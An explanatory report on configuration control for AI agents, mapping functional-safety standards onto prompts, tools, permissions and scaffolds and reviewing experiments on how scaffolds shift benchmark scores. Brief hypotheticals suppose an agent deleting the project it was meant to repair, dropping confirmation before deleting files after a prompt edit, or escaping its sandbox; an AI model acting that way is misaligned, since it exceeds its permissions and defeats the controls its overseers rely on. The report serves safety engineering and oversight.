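# Configuration control when AI capability depends on prompts, tools and scaffolding

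## What is a configuration, in safety engineering and in an AI system?

Configuration control is the engineering practice of recording exactly what a product consists of when someone approves it, and examining later changes against that record. The United States Department of Defense began it in the 1950s to manage military hardware, and most other industries have since adopted it. It fits AI models awkwardly, because much of what a model can do depends on the software and settings around it. In a chat window, a large language model returns text, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on it. With a terminal for running commands, stored credentials for a company's servers and several hours to work, the same model can read files, change code, log in to other machines and try again when something fails. The chat assistant and the agent use the same weights, the numerical parameters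 that a model has after training. But a buyer who has read only the assistant's safety tests knows little about the agent's risks.

Anyone who relies on a safety assessment of such a model therefore needs to know whether it covered the weights, the model with a stated set of tools, or a complete deployed product. Specialists disagree about which it should cover. The assessed item is whatever the safety conclusion applies to. Readers also need to know when the assessment stops being valid. Companies rewrite a model's instructions, connect new tools and raise time limits without retraining it, and some of these changes should lead to a reassessment. A reassessment trigger is any change or event that should do so.

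### The vocabulary of configuration management

Engineers have settled terms for most of this. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 10007, *Quality management — Guidelines for configuration management* (2017), divides the work into planning, identification, change control, status accounting (keeping the records) and audit.

ISO (2017) defines a **configuration** as the "interrelated functional and physical characteristics of a product or service" that are set out in its documentation. In other words, it is the identified set of parts and settings that make up a system at a given time. The word "interrelated" is important because a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but a system that has both can leak the files.

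A **configuration item** is a part that engineers track as a unit. ISO's definition requires it to serve an end-use function but doesn't specify its size. The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary (2017) allows anything from a minor hardware component to an entire system with its documentation. The choice of what to track matters because changes to untracked parts don't appear in the records.

A **baseline** is an approved configuration, fixed at a point in time, against which engineers define later changes. According to *Configuration Management*, an entry in the systems engineering reference guide SEBoK, a baseline can generally change only through formal procedures. The current configuration is the baseline plus every change approved since. If the records are good, an engineer who has never seen the product can use them to work out what should be running today.

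**Change control** is the process that keeps this sum correct. ISO 10007 divides it into four steps: documenting the need for a change, evaluating the change, deciding on it, and implementing and verifying it. The deciding authority is traditionally a change control board, which can approve, reject or defer a proposal. The evaluation step includes **impact analysis**, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as identifying every system and software product that a requested change affects and estimating the resources the work needs. Safety engineers also need to identify the safety claims that the change affects and the test results that support those claims.

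A **configuration audit** compares a system with its records. NASA's *SWE-084*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, calls for two kinds of audit. A functional audit uses test results and other evidence to check that the software meets its requirements. A physical audit checks that the delivered software matches its design documents, including the version number. Before a launch, for example, auditors confirm that the spacecraft carries the correct version of the flight software. Audits are needed even under strict change control, because a change board can rule only on changes submitted to it.

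These habits matter especially in functional safety. The 61508 Association's *What is Functional Safety?* explains that the term covers the part of overall safety that depends on a safety-related system working correctly, typically a sensor, a processor and an actuator. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a thermal sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but does not count as functional safety. Functional safety depends on settings as well as parts, so a technician who raises the cut-off temperature makes the motor less safe without replacing any parts.

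Safety claims are limited in scope for the same reason. In the joint vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property, under stated conditions and for a stated duration. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that claims usually relate to specified versions of a product. "This model cannot break into a corporate network" is not a claim in that sense, because it does not state which tools or how much time the model had.

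### The parts that can change without training

A language model continues text. Everything it does depends on its context window, the text in front of it at that moment, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts it. To act on the world, the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that selects its input, runs its tool calls and determines when the model stops.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe this arrangement formally. They write the surrounding system as three procedures, C, U and T, which run a model m on a task x. At each step t the following happens:

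cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

The state sₜ holds the history, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. C builds the context cₜ from that state by selecting which instructions, tool descriptions and history the model receives. The model then samples an action aₜ from πₘ, its probability distribution over responses to that context. U executes the action, collects an observation oₜ (such as a command's output) and updates the state. T checks the state at every step to determine whether the loop ends. A system without this loop answers once and stops, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes it as a generator, not an agent.

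Writers disagree on what to call the system surrounding the model. The AI developer Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and reserves "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs tests and grades the results. Some authors call the material assembled before a run the scaffold and the software that executes the run the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, reject that division because the software keeps rebuilding the material during the run. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts everything except the model as harness, including the prompts and the sampling settings. For configuration control, it helps to distinguish the scaffold, meaning the software itself, from the prompts, tools and permissions it handles, because different people control them.

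The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it, the user works with the product, and outside suppliers provide tools or content. One company is often both developer and deployer.

| Part | How it alters what the model sees or can do | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that precede the user's input | Gives the model its role, rules and procedures on every call | Developer or deployer |
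| Tool list and tool descriptions | Fix which actions the model can request, and what it reads about each | Deployer; outside suppliers for third-party tools |
| Permissions | Settle which actions run at once, which wait for approval and which the software refuses | Deployer or user |
| Retrieval sources: documents or records that the software fetches into the model's input | Add facts to the context, and sometimes errors or stray instructions | Deployer chooses the sources; outsiders often write the content |
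| Memory | Brings notes and preferences from earlier sessions into new ones | User or deployer; in some products the agent writes its own notes |
| Scaffold | Selects the input, runs the tool calls and ends the run | Deployer, or the developer where it sells a finished agent |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Make the choice among likely next words more or less random | Deployer, within the developer's limits |
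| Inference budget: the computation, tokens or attempts available for a task | Limits how long the model can reason and how often it can retry | Deployer or user, within the developer's limits |
| Safety filters | Stop or replace some inputs and outputs on their way to or from the model | Developer; deployers may add their own |

Gertler and colleagues divide the system differently, into eight components, with separate entries for sandboxing and for the checks that a system runs on its own output. They include a component only if it recurs across systems, corresponds to a separable mechanism or point of failure, and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. This rule for choosing configuration items is stricter than ISO's and more useful for this purpose. However, its evidence comes from coding agents, and they treat its fit to other kinds of agent as a hypothesis.

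Permissions deserve their own line, separate from the sandbox, under the rule about separate points of failure. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent's code can reach. Permissions govern what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete the project it was meant to repair if its permissions allow it, and no approval rule will contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. If a supplier reports only that the product has "a security layer", the customer can't tell which of these failures to worry about.

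Instructions and enforcement differ in a similar way. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a scaffold whose editable parts are all files, including a system prompt, a list of guardrails and plugins. The model receives the prompt and the guardrails as text, which it may or may not follow. The plugins are code that runs around each tool call, and the model can't choose whether it runs. If a deployer moves the rule "never delete customer records" from the permission settings to the system prompt, the wording stays the same, but the rule now protects the records only when the model follows it.

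The parts also differ in when they take effect. In the same scaffold, the system prompt and the memory file enter the context on every call, but a skill, which is a written procedure for a specialist job, enters only when the model invokes it. An edit to the system prompt can therefore show up in any test, while an edit to a skill can show up only in tests where the model invokes that skill. To test for such an edit, a tester has to know that the skill exists.

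### Fixed weights and a changing system

In the formal description above, the weights enter only through the distribution πₘ. If the weights are fixed, the same context and sampling settings give the same probabilities for each response. The context can still change, and so can what happens to the response. For example, if the model writes a command to delete a directory, the chat window displays it as text, whereas the terminal runs it.

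Many scaffolds contain routing rules that send different subtasks to different models. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists these rules, along with the choice of model, among the ordinary settings of a harness. A deployer can therefore change which model handles part of a task by editing one line of a routing file, without changing any model's weights.

The line between weights and scaffold is also less sharp than the table suggests, because developers give some models their final training inside a particular scaffold. Gertler and colleagues conclude that a description of the harness should also record the exact model version and configuration paired with it. An assessor who tests a model trained this way in an unfamiliar scaffold may be testing it under conditions its developer did not prepare it for.

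Change control is harder when people make changes without proposing them to anyone. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) notes that vendors write the built-in system prompt and that users typically cannot modify it, although some products let them customise it through configuration files. Users can change memory far more freely. User-level memory files load whenever the agent starts, and project-level files load when it starts in that project's folder, so the same product can start with different instructions in two folders on one computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users change instruction files, tool configurations, permission rules, the sandbox setting and the choice of model, unless an organisation's managed policy prevents them. Outside suppliers can also alter a tool after the deployer has vetted it, and the altered tool keeps the trust that the deployer gave to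 the earlier version.

Classical change control assumes that a board or other designated authority has power over the whole configuration. A deployed AI agent seldom has such an authority. The developer can vouch for the weights and perhaps the filters, and the deployer can vouch for the prompt and the scaffold. But neither may know what a user's memory file currently contains or what a web page will contain when the agent retrieves it. An auditor who compares only the model's version number with the baseline will find a match even if these other parts of the configuration have changed.

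Gertler and colleagues respond by separating the record of a release from the record of a run. The release record identifies what the supplier shipped and which parts it declared changeable. Each run record would list the starting configuration, any material changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. They want the starting configuration recorded even for a harness that cannot alter itself, because deployment settings, project instructions or the selected model may already differ from the release defaults when the run begins.

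## How do safety standards handle settings and changes after approval?

Functional safety standards let manufacturers change software after an assessor has approved the product, provided each change goes through a set procedure. Users can adjust certain settings without that procedure because the original assessment covered every value those settings can take. A system prompt looks like such a setting, but a safety engineer could treat it as one only if the assessment had covered every possible prompt.

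### A change request under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general functional safety standard, which several industries have adapted for their own products. Part 3 covers software, and clause 7.8 of the current second edition (IEC, 2010) governs software modification. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, paraphrases that clause and lists the evidence each step should produce.

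If the software in a gas detector already running at several plants rounds a reading the wrong way, an engineer who wants to correct it files a modification request with the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Next, before anyone edits the code, an impact analysis identifies the faulty module, the other modules and documents the change affects, and the tests the team will have to run. An authorised person then weighs the hazards the change would remove against any it would introduce, and approves or refuses the request.

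If the change affects functional safety, the team must return to the appropriate phase of the software lifecycle, which runs from safety requirements through design and coding to integration and validation. They return to coding to fix a coding error, but if the requirement specified the wrong precision, they must correct the requirement and repeat the phases that follow. Because the amount of work depends on the phase where the error entered, a one-line edit can take more work than a long one.

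The team next re-verifies the changed module and every module the analysis marked as affected. It may also have to revalidate the complete system, depending on the impact and the safety integrity level. This level rates how dependably a safety function must work, on a four-level scale. The final record links the request to the impact analysis, the version history, the revised documents and the new test results. The 61508 Association also expects manufacturers to keep master copies of released software for as long as it is in service, and to be able to rebuild earlier baselines.

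Configuration management under this standard covers the product's own code as well as the tools and development environments manufacturers use to build and test it. Integration test results must identify the software and hardware revisions and the test environment. An AI test report that identifies only the model would not meet that requirement.

### The same procedure in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Part 8 of its second edition (2018) has separate clauses for configuration management and change management. A change request must give the reason for the change, describe it exactly and identify the configuration it is based on. An analysis then identifies the documents and components affected, the potential effect on functional safety, and the parties who need to take part. Several parties may be needed because a carmaker may buy the brake controller from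 one supplier and the radar from another, so the company proposing a change often does not hold all the evidence. After the analysis, authorised people accept, reject or delay the request.

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Its configuration management process covers baselines, problem reports, change control and change review. The standard sorts a project's records into two categories, one with full change control and one with lighter rules, and puts more records under full control at the higher levels. When engineers modify previously approved software, they trace requirements, data flow, control flow or timing to find the affected area, then re-verify it.

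All three standards base the amount of retesting on the analysed effect of a change, whatever its size, so engineers must be able to work out that effect before they run the tests.

### Settings that may vary

Some settings are outside the modification procedure because the manufacturer designed them to vary. In a pressure transmitter, for example, the user can adjust the measuring range, alarm levels and network address, but cannot reprogram the device. Under the 61508 Association's conditions for such data, the manufacturer must state the permitted range of each parameter and the authorised combinations of parameters, and show that they are consistent with the safety requirements. The device must also protect the parameters against out-of-range values, unauthorised changes and corruption.

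ISO 26262 distinguishes configuration data from calibration data. Configuration data selects among variants of the code during the software build, for instance to include or leave out a feature. Calibration data supplies parameter values after the build, such as an engine's idle speed or a code for the country of sale. For safety-related calibration data, developers must specify valid values, units, ranges and known dependencies between parameters. They must also include mechanisms that detect unintended changes, such as plausibility checks, duplicate storage or error-detecting codes. The standard's definition of calibration data excludes executable and interpretable code, such as a script that calculates the idle speed, and this restriction matters for AI.

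The closest equivalent in DO-178C is the parameter data item, a separately managed set of data that influences the software without altering its executable code. A table of the optional equipment on a particular aircraft is one example. Engineers may verify the data separately from the program only if four conditions hold:

- Tests show that the program correctly handles every data file that fits the defined structure and attributes.
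- The program also copes safely with files that do not fit.
- Engineers can verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- The project's records allow them to manage the file separately.

If any of these fails, they must verify the program and the data together.

DO-178C also allows user-modifiable software, which an airline can change without a new review by the certification authority, the aircraft manufacturer or the equipment supplier. For example, an airline might rewrite the reports that its engine-monitoring system produces. Because the user may change the code itself, nobody can check every permitted version in advance, so the approval depends on isolation. The developer must protect the rest of the software from the modifiable part, and any software that provides this protection must meet the same level as the software it protects. The airline becomes responsible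 for managing and verifying its own changes, and must stay within the constraints of the original approval.

Settings can therefore remain free to vary if engineers have either verified every permitted value or shown that no value can interfere with the safety functions.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that a vessel can safely hold 10 bar and that an automatic valve cuts off the supply when the measured pressure reaches a trip setting. In the worst case, pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second. The sensor may read 0.2 bar too low, and the valve takes 2 seconds to close. The user can adjust the trip setting S, in bar, and a damping time τ, in seconds, which smooths out noise in the reading but delays it by about the same time. The highest pressure that the vessel can reach is then:

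S + 0.2 + 0.5 × (τ + 2) = S + 0.5τ + 1.2

To keep the peak pressure at or below 10 bar, S + 0.5τ must not exceed 8.8. The manufacturer permits trip settings from 6.5 to 8.5 bar and damping times from 0 to 2 seconds, subject to that limit. The limit is necessary because a trip setting and a damping time can each be within range but unsafe together. The pressure peaks at a safe 9.7 bar with a trip setting of 8.5 bar and no damping, or with a setting of 7.5 bar and 2 seconds of damping. A setting of 8.5 bar with 2 seconds of damping would let it reach 10.7 bar.

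The peak rises steadily with both settings, so the worst permitted cases lie along the limit. Testers can concentrate on its two ends, 8.5 bar with 0.6 seconds and 7.8 bar with 2 seconds, which both give a predicted peak of exactly 10 bar. They also confirm that the device refuses pairs just beyond the limit and detects corrupted values in its memory. A real design would add a safety margin, but the method would be the same.

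If a technician later raises the trip setting from 7.0 to 7.5 bar, with 1 second of damping, the predicted peak rises from 8.7 to 9.2 bar. The plant should record and check the new setting, but the software needs no new assessment. If the technician tries to enter a trip setting of 9 bar, the device should reject it. Allowing that value would require a modification request to change the approved range.

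### Does a prompt meet the same conditions?

The manufacturer could approve the whole range in this example because it could list the settings, bound them, trace their effects and test how they interact. Natural-language prompts and open-ended tools, such as a terminal, only partly meet these conditions.

A deployer can store a system prompt as a file, give it a version number and detect any edit, so a prompt is as easy to identify as a trip setting. But the file has no fixed set of parameters, and a new sentence can introduce a role, a priority or an exception that no earlier version contained. Similarly, a terminal is a single entry on a list of tools, but what it can do depends on the installed programs, the reachable network and the stored passwords. Installing a new program can change what the terminal can do without changing its entry on the list.

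**Bounding.** The number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are nonsense, and a deployer could use templates to restrict the rest. The harder problem is that testers can't find the extreme values of wording and infer the results in between, as they can with pressure, because wording has no scale.

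*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes this problem for AI in general. Testers of conventional software can check boundary values because they can identify the boundaries and the program behaves predictably between them. Both conditions may fail for an AI component, and defects have turned up far from the expected edge cases. Passing tests with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a slightly different prompt would pass.

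An engineer can calculate how changing a pressure vessel's trip setting by half a bar will affect the vessel, but there is no equivalent calculation for adding a sentence to a language model's prompt. Suppose a deployer adds "avoid unnecessary questions" to stop an agent from interrupting users. The agent might also stop asking for confirmation before it deletes files, even though the prompt still includes the instruction to ask.

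ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (its text also appears as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024), describes a similar problem in training. In conventional software, engineers usually design safety measures not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one separately. In a trained model, data added to reduce one risk can weaken the measures against another. The report makes this point about training data, but it plausibly applies to prompts too, since the model responds to all its instructions together.

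**Testing interactions.** Testers can check how ordinary settings interact without trying every configuration. A device with twenty yes-or-no settings has more than a million complete configurations, but eight well-chosen ones include every combination of values for every pair of settings. Testers can't construct such a set for a free-form prompt because it has no agreed list of factors to combine. If the AI can use a terminal, the important interactions may also involve a sequence of actions. For example, one command downloads a program, a second changes its permissions and a third runs it. Testing each command alone would miss their combined effect.

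A deployer can still run the same tests before and after a prompt edit and compare the results. This is useful evidence about the two versions, but it does not establish a safe range around them. Under the standards, then, a prompt is more like source code than calibration data. It is text that a system interprets, and ISO 26262 excludes such text from its definition of calibration data. If safety depends on the prompt, each edit should go through the modification procedure, with its own impact analysis and retesting. That would be a considerable burden for a company that revises its prompts every week.

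### Limits outside the model

Engineers can restore some of the missing conditions by restricting what the model's output can do, while leaving the prompt free to change. Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel uses a language model to recommend settings. The model gets one tool instead of a terminal, and the tool accepts only a trip setting S and a damping time τ. Ordinary software rejects any pair for which S + 0.5τ exceeds 8.8. The prompt may still be impossible to analyse, but no prompt can make this tool set an unsafe pair. If the model has no other way to change the device, the claim that the settings keep the vessel at or below 10 bar now depends on the check and on protecting it from being altered or bypassed.

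This resembles the isolation that DO-178C requires for user-modifiable software, and TR 5469 allows for it directly. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels A to D by their effect on a safety function. Level D applies when separation, for instance through a sandbox, prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. Engineers can then apply existing functional safety standards whatever the type of AI, and the model may continue to learn in operation. At levels A to C, TR 5469 allows learning only during development.

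However, the check protects only against excessive pressure. A badly instructed model could repeatedly set the trip at 6.5 bar, the lowest permitted setting, and so shut the plant down needlessly whenever pressure rose a little. The owner could add a rule against that, but each rule covers only a harm that someone has anticipated and can express in code. For example, a program can check that an email is going to an approved address more easily than it can check that the email is true. Adelard likewise recommends limiting an AI component's outputs or designing the system to stay safe whatever those outputs are, but warns that the complexity of AI tasks may make failures hard for both automated monitors and people to detect.

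Restrictions also work poorly on general-purpose tools. A list of approved terminal commands provides little protection if it includes a programming language such as Python, because the model can write a program that does what the unlisted commands would do. The deployer can remove Python, which makes the agent less useful, or run the terminal in a sandbox and make claims only about the sandbox's boundary. Either way, the permission rules and sandbox settings become safety-critical parts of the configuration. A deployer who relies on these protections to edit prompts freely has to strictly control changes to the protections.

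### What the AI-specific documents add

TR 5469 finds every modification technique in IEC 61508-3 applicable to AI. Its main addition is that developers should plan for events that could require a change, such as detected anomalies or shifting demands on the system, and define a "model change protocol" with the actions to take in each case. Impact analysis should also cover whether the AI element suits the operating context into which engineers integrate it. For a language model, that context could reasonably include its tools and scaffold, although the report's two worked examples are much narrower. One is a network that interprets camera images for a car, and the other estimates distances for a warehouse robot.

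Adelard finds that configuration control for AI need not differ much from conventional practice. It should cover the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final trained model. The list does not name prompts, retrieval sources or tools, but all three meet Adelard's general criterion, which is any element that may affect the final system's behaviour. The report does mention that language models could summarise plant data for operators or draft safety documents.

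According to Adelard, the difficulty is the impact analysis. Even reordering the training data can significantly alter a model, so any change to the training inputs is likely to require complete revalidation. Updates to other components or to the operating environment can also make the existing test data unsuitable. Adelard concludes that an operator may be able to maintain the safety justification only for systems where very few changes are expected. Nuclear plant operators can plan for that stability, but few companies that sell AI agents could accept so few changes.

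ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles. It also covers operation, when manufacturers monitor the system in the field and maintain the safety argument. This approach fits a component that recognises pedestrians well, because the manufacturer defines both the component's task and the vehicle around it, whereas the supplier of a general-purpose model defines neither the model's task nor the system around it.

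Risk management standards have a similar gap. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that AI risk management standards predate general-purpose AI and change less often than leading developers' safety frameworks. They also report that IEC reviews its standards every 3 to 12 years.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring AI into the scope of the standard itself. IEC still lists parts 1 and 3 as in development, although voting on part 3 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new part 3 adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that a change has broken nothing else. The contents list of IEC's 2025 draft of part 3 also separates systems with fixed, limited and open functionality in its guidance on configuration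 by data. An agent with a terminal would presumably count as open and a pressure transmitter as fixed.

The new edition's application to a language model will depend on the model's class under a scheme taken from TR 5469. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For class II, they need additional methods to demonstrate the required properties, and for class III, no adequate methods are known. The draft of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion specification that was still in preparation when IEC circulated the draft. For class III, the draft extends the concept of safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software.

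A company that wanted to put a general-purpose model inside a safety function would therefore first have to show that the model belonged in class II. It would need to state which properties the function requires of the model, and then find methods that demonstrate them for the exact prompt, tools and scaffold in use. Under these documents, it is easier to justify keeping the model outside the safety function, behind limits that ordinary software enforces.

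## How much does capability change when the weights stay the same?

Changing a model's scaffold while keeping its weights fixed can leave its test score unchanged or move it by tens of percentage points. Researchers have documented both outcomes and disagree about which is typical. This disagreement matters for any safety conclusion based on a capability test, because evaluators test the model in one scaffold and users may run it in another. The idea that capability can change without retraining goes back at least to 2023, when Davidson and colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The controlled experiments below are from 2026.

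### Three scaffolds on the same questions

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

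ReAct, the simplest of the three, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, carries out the plan with tools, then judges the answer and can ask for more work. In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh session. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder level, with differences in percentage points.

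| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Best minus worst | Difference between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

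The 28-point difference for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, has a 95% interval of 21 to 36 points. These figures exclude runs interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's interface, all of which used one of the two planning scaffolds. Excluding them amounts to assuming they would have succeeded as often as the rest. Counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points (7 to 22). The real effect probably lies between the two estimates.

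ReAct also differed in its tools, giving the model an interactive web browser, whereas both planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The last column of the table therefore isolates the effect of the scaffold's structure better than the column before it. By that measure, structure hardly matters for Opus 4.7, but it makes a large difference for Haiku 4.5 and a moderate one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku does better with the rater and Gemini with the fixed plan.

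The best-minus-worst figure also overstates small effects. It can't be negative, so its interval excludes zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5 that interval runs from 2 to 13 points, but a direct comparison of the best and worst scaffolds gives an interval from −2 to 13, which is compatible with no difference.

### Other reports of large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Its evidence comes from leaderboards, companies and research papers. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standardised scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench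 Verified, another set of repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. An automated process that rewrote the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%.

These cases show that large differences occur, but they give little evidence of how often. Several come from companies reporting on their own scaffolds, and a company has more reason to publish a 14-point gain than a failure to find one. The scaffolds also differ in many ways, so readers can't tell which feature produced the gain, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

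They therefore ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold lacked retries, checks on the model's output and a way to shorten a long history. The full scaffold had all three and could also return to an earlier checkpoint. Moving from minimal to full raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. Averaged over the nine combinations, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

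The study's design favoured that result. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores, which limited the differences between models, and compared a deliberately bare scaffold with a well-equipped one. They don't claim that the ratio holds generally.

### Studies that find small effects

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and used the repaired version to test scaffolds that people use in practice. Three models with downloadable weights attempted all 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds, with one counted attempt per task. Of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all runs, the scaffold explained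 0.3% of the variance in success or failure, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Another 65% was variation between individual runs that none of these factors explained.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, two identical runs typically disagreed on 13% of tasks. Two runs in different scaffolds also disagreed on 13%, and two runs with different models disagreed on 26%.

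Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 447 tasks. Averaged over those four, the scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For individual models, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

Some pairings of model and scaffold still produced clear effects. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (90% interval 7 to 23). An assessor who had tested only the Qwen model would have concluded that OpenCode was the weakest of the three.

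The Qwen deficit probably comes from a small difference in how the two tools handle a response that reaches the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. On the larger set, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although a change of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.076).

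### How both can be right

A share of variance can look tiny when the difference behind it is large. Suppose that researchers test two scaffolds equally often, that the average success rate is p, and that the two rates differ by d. The scaffold's share of the variance in success or failure is then:

d² / (4p(1 − p))

If one scaffold solves 40% of tasks and the other 60%, then p is 0.5, d is 0.2 and the share is 4%. The 28-point difference for Opus 4.7 would come to about 9%. The share is small because the total also includes the variation between easy and hard tasks and between repeated runs. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, the share is 0.3% even though the difference for Inkling is 7.5 points, so the share does not measure how far a change of scaffold moves the score.

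The ratio of 7.8 leaves out both kinds of variation because it compares average scores. The same calculation on the nine average scores that Dan and colleagues report gives a ratio of about 0.2, so the two experiments give different results even on the same measure. Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Inkling scores well below the other two, which increases the variance between models, and without it the ratio rises to about 0.8. Such a ratio depends on how similar the chosen models are and how good the chosen scaffolds are, so neither 7.8 nor 0.2 describes AI agents in general.

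Scaffold effects are also hard to detect when models already solve nearly every task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 96% to 98% of the tasks in every scaffold, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only about 4 points.

A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can also cause large differences in scores. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who used only the minimal adapter would have underestimated the system by 54 points and might have blamed the model.

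Chance accounts for many of the smaller differences. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified spread by up to 6 points. Their own results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set also varied between runs. In the first run, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they combined the runs. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

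Together, the experiments suggest mature products usually perform within about 5 points of each other on familiar coding tasks. The differences are larger when a scaffold lacks something the model or task needs, such as room to finish a long answer.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Starace predicted that better models would need less help from their scaffolds, which would shrink the problem with each release, but among Anthropic's models this held only on the easier GAIA questions. On those, the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable model, was the most sensitive to its scaffold.

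That reversal is weaker than it looks, because it depends on ReAct, which had different tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools differed by 26, 3.5 and 1.3 points on the harder questions, which fits the original prediction. The Opus result is better evidence that strong models respond to a combined change in tools and structure than that they need elaborate planning.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and gave the strongest a lead of only 0.6 points, or two tasks.

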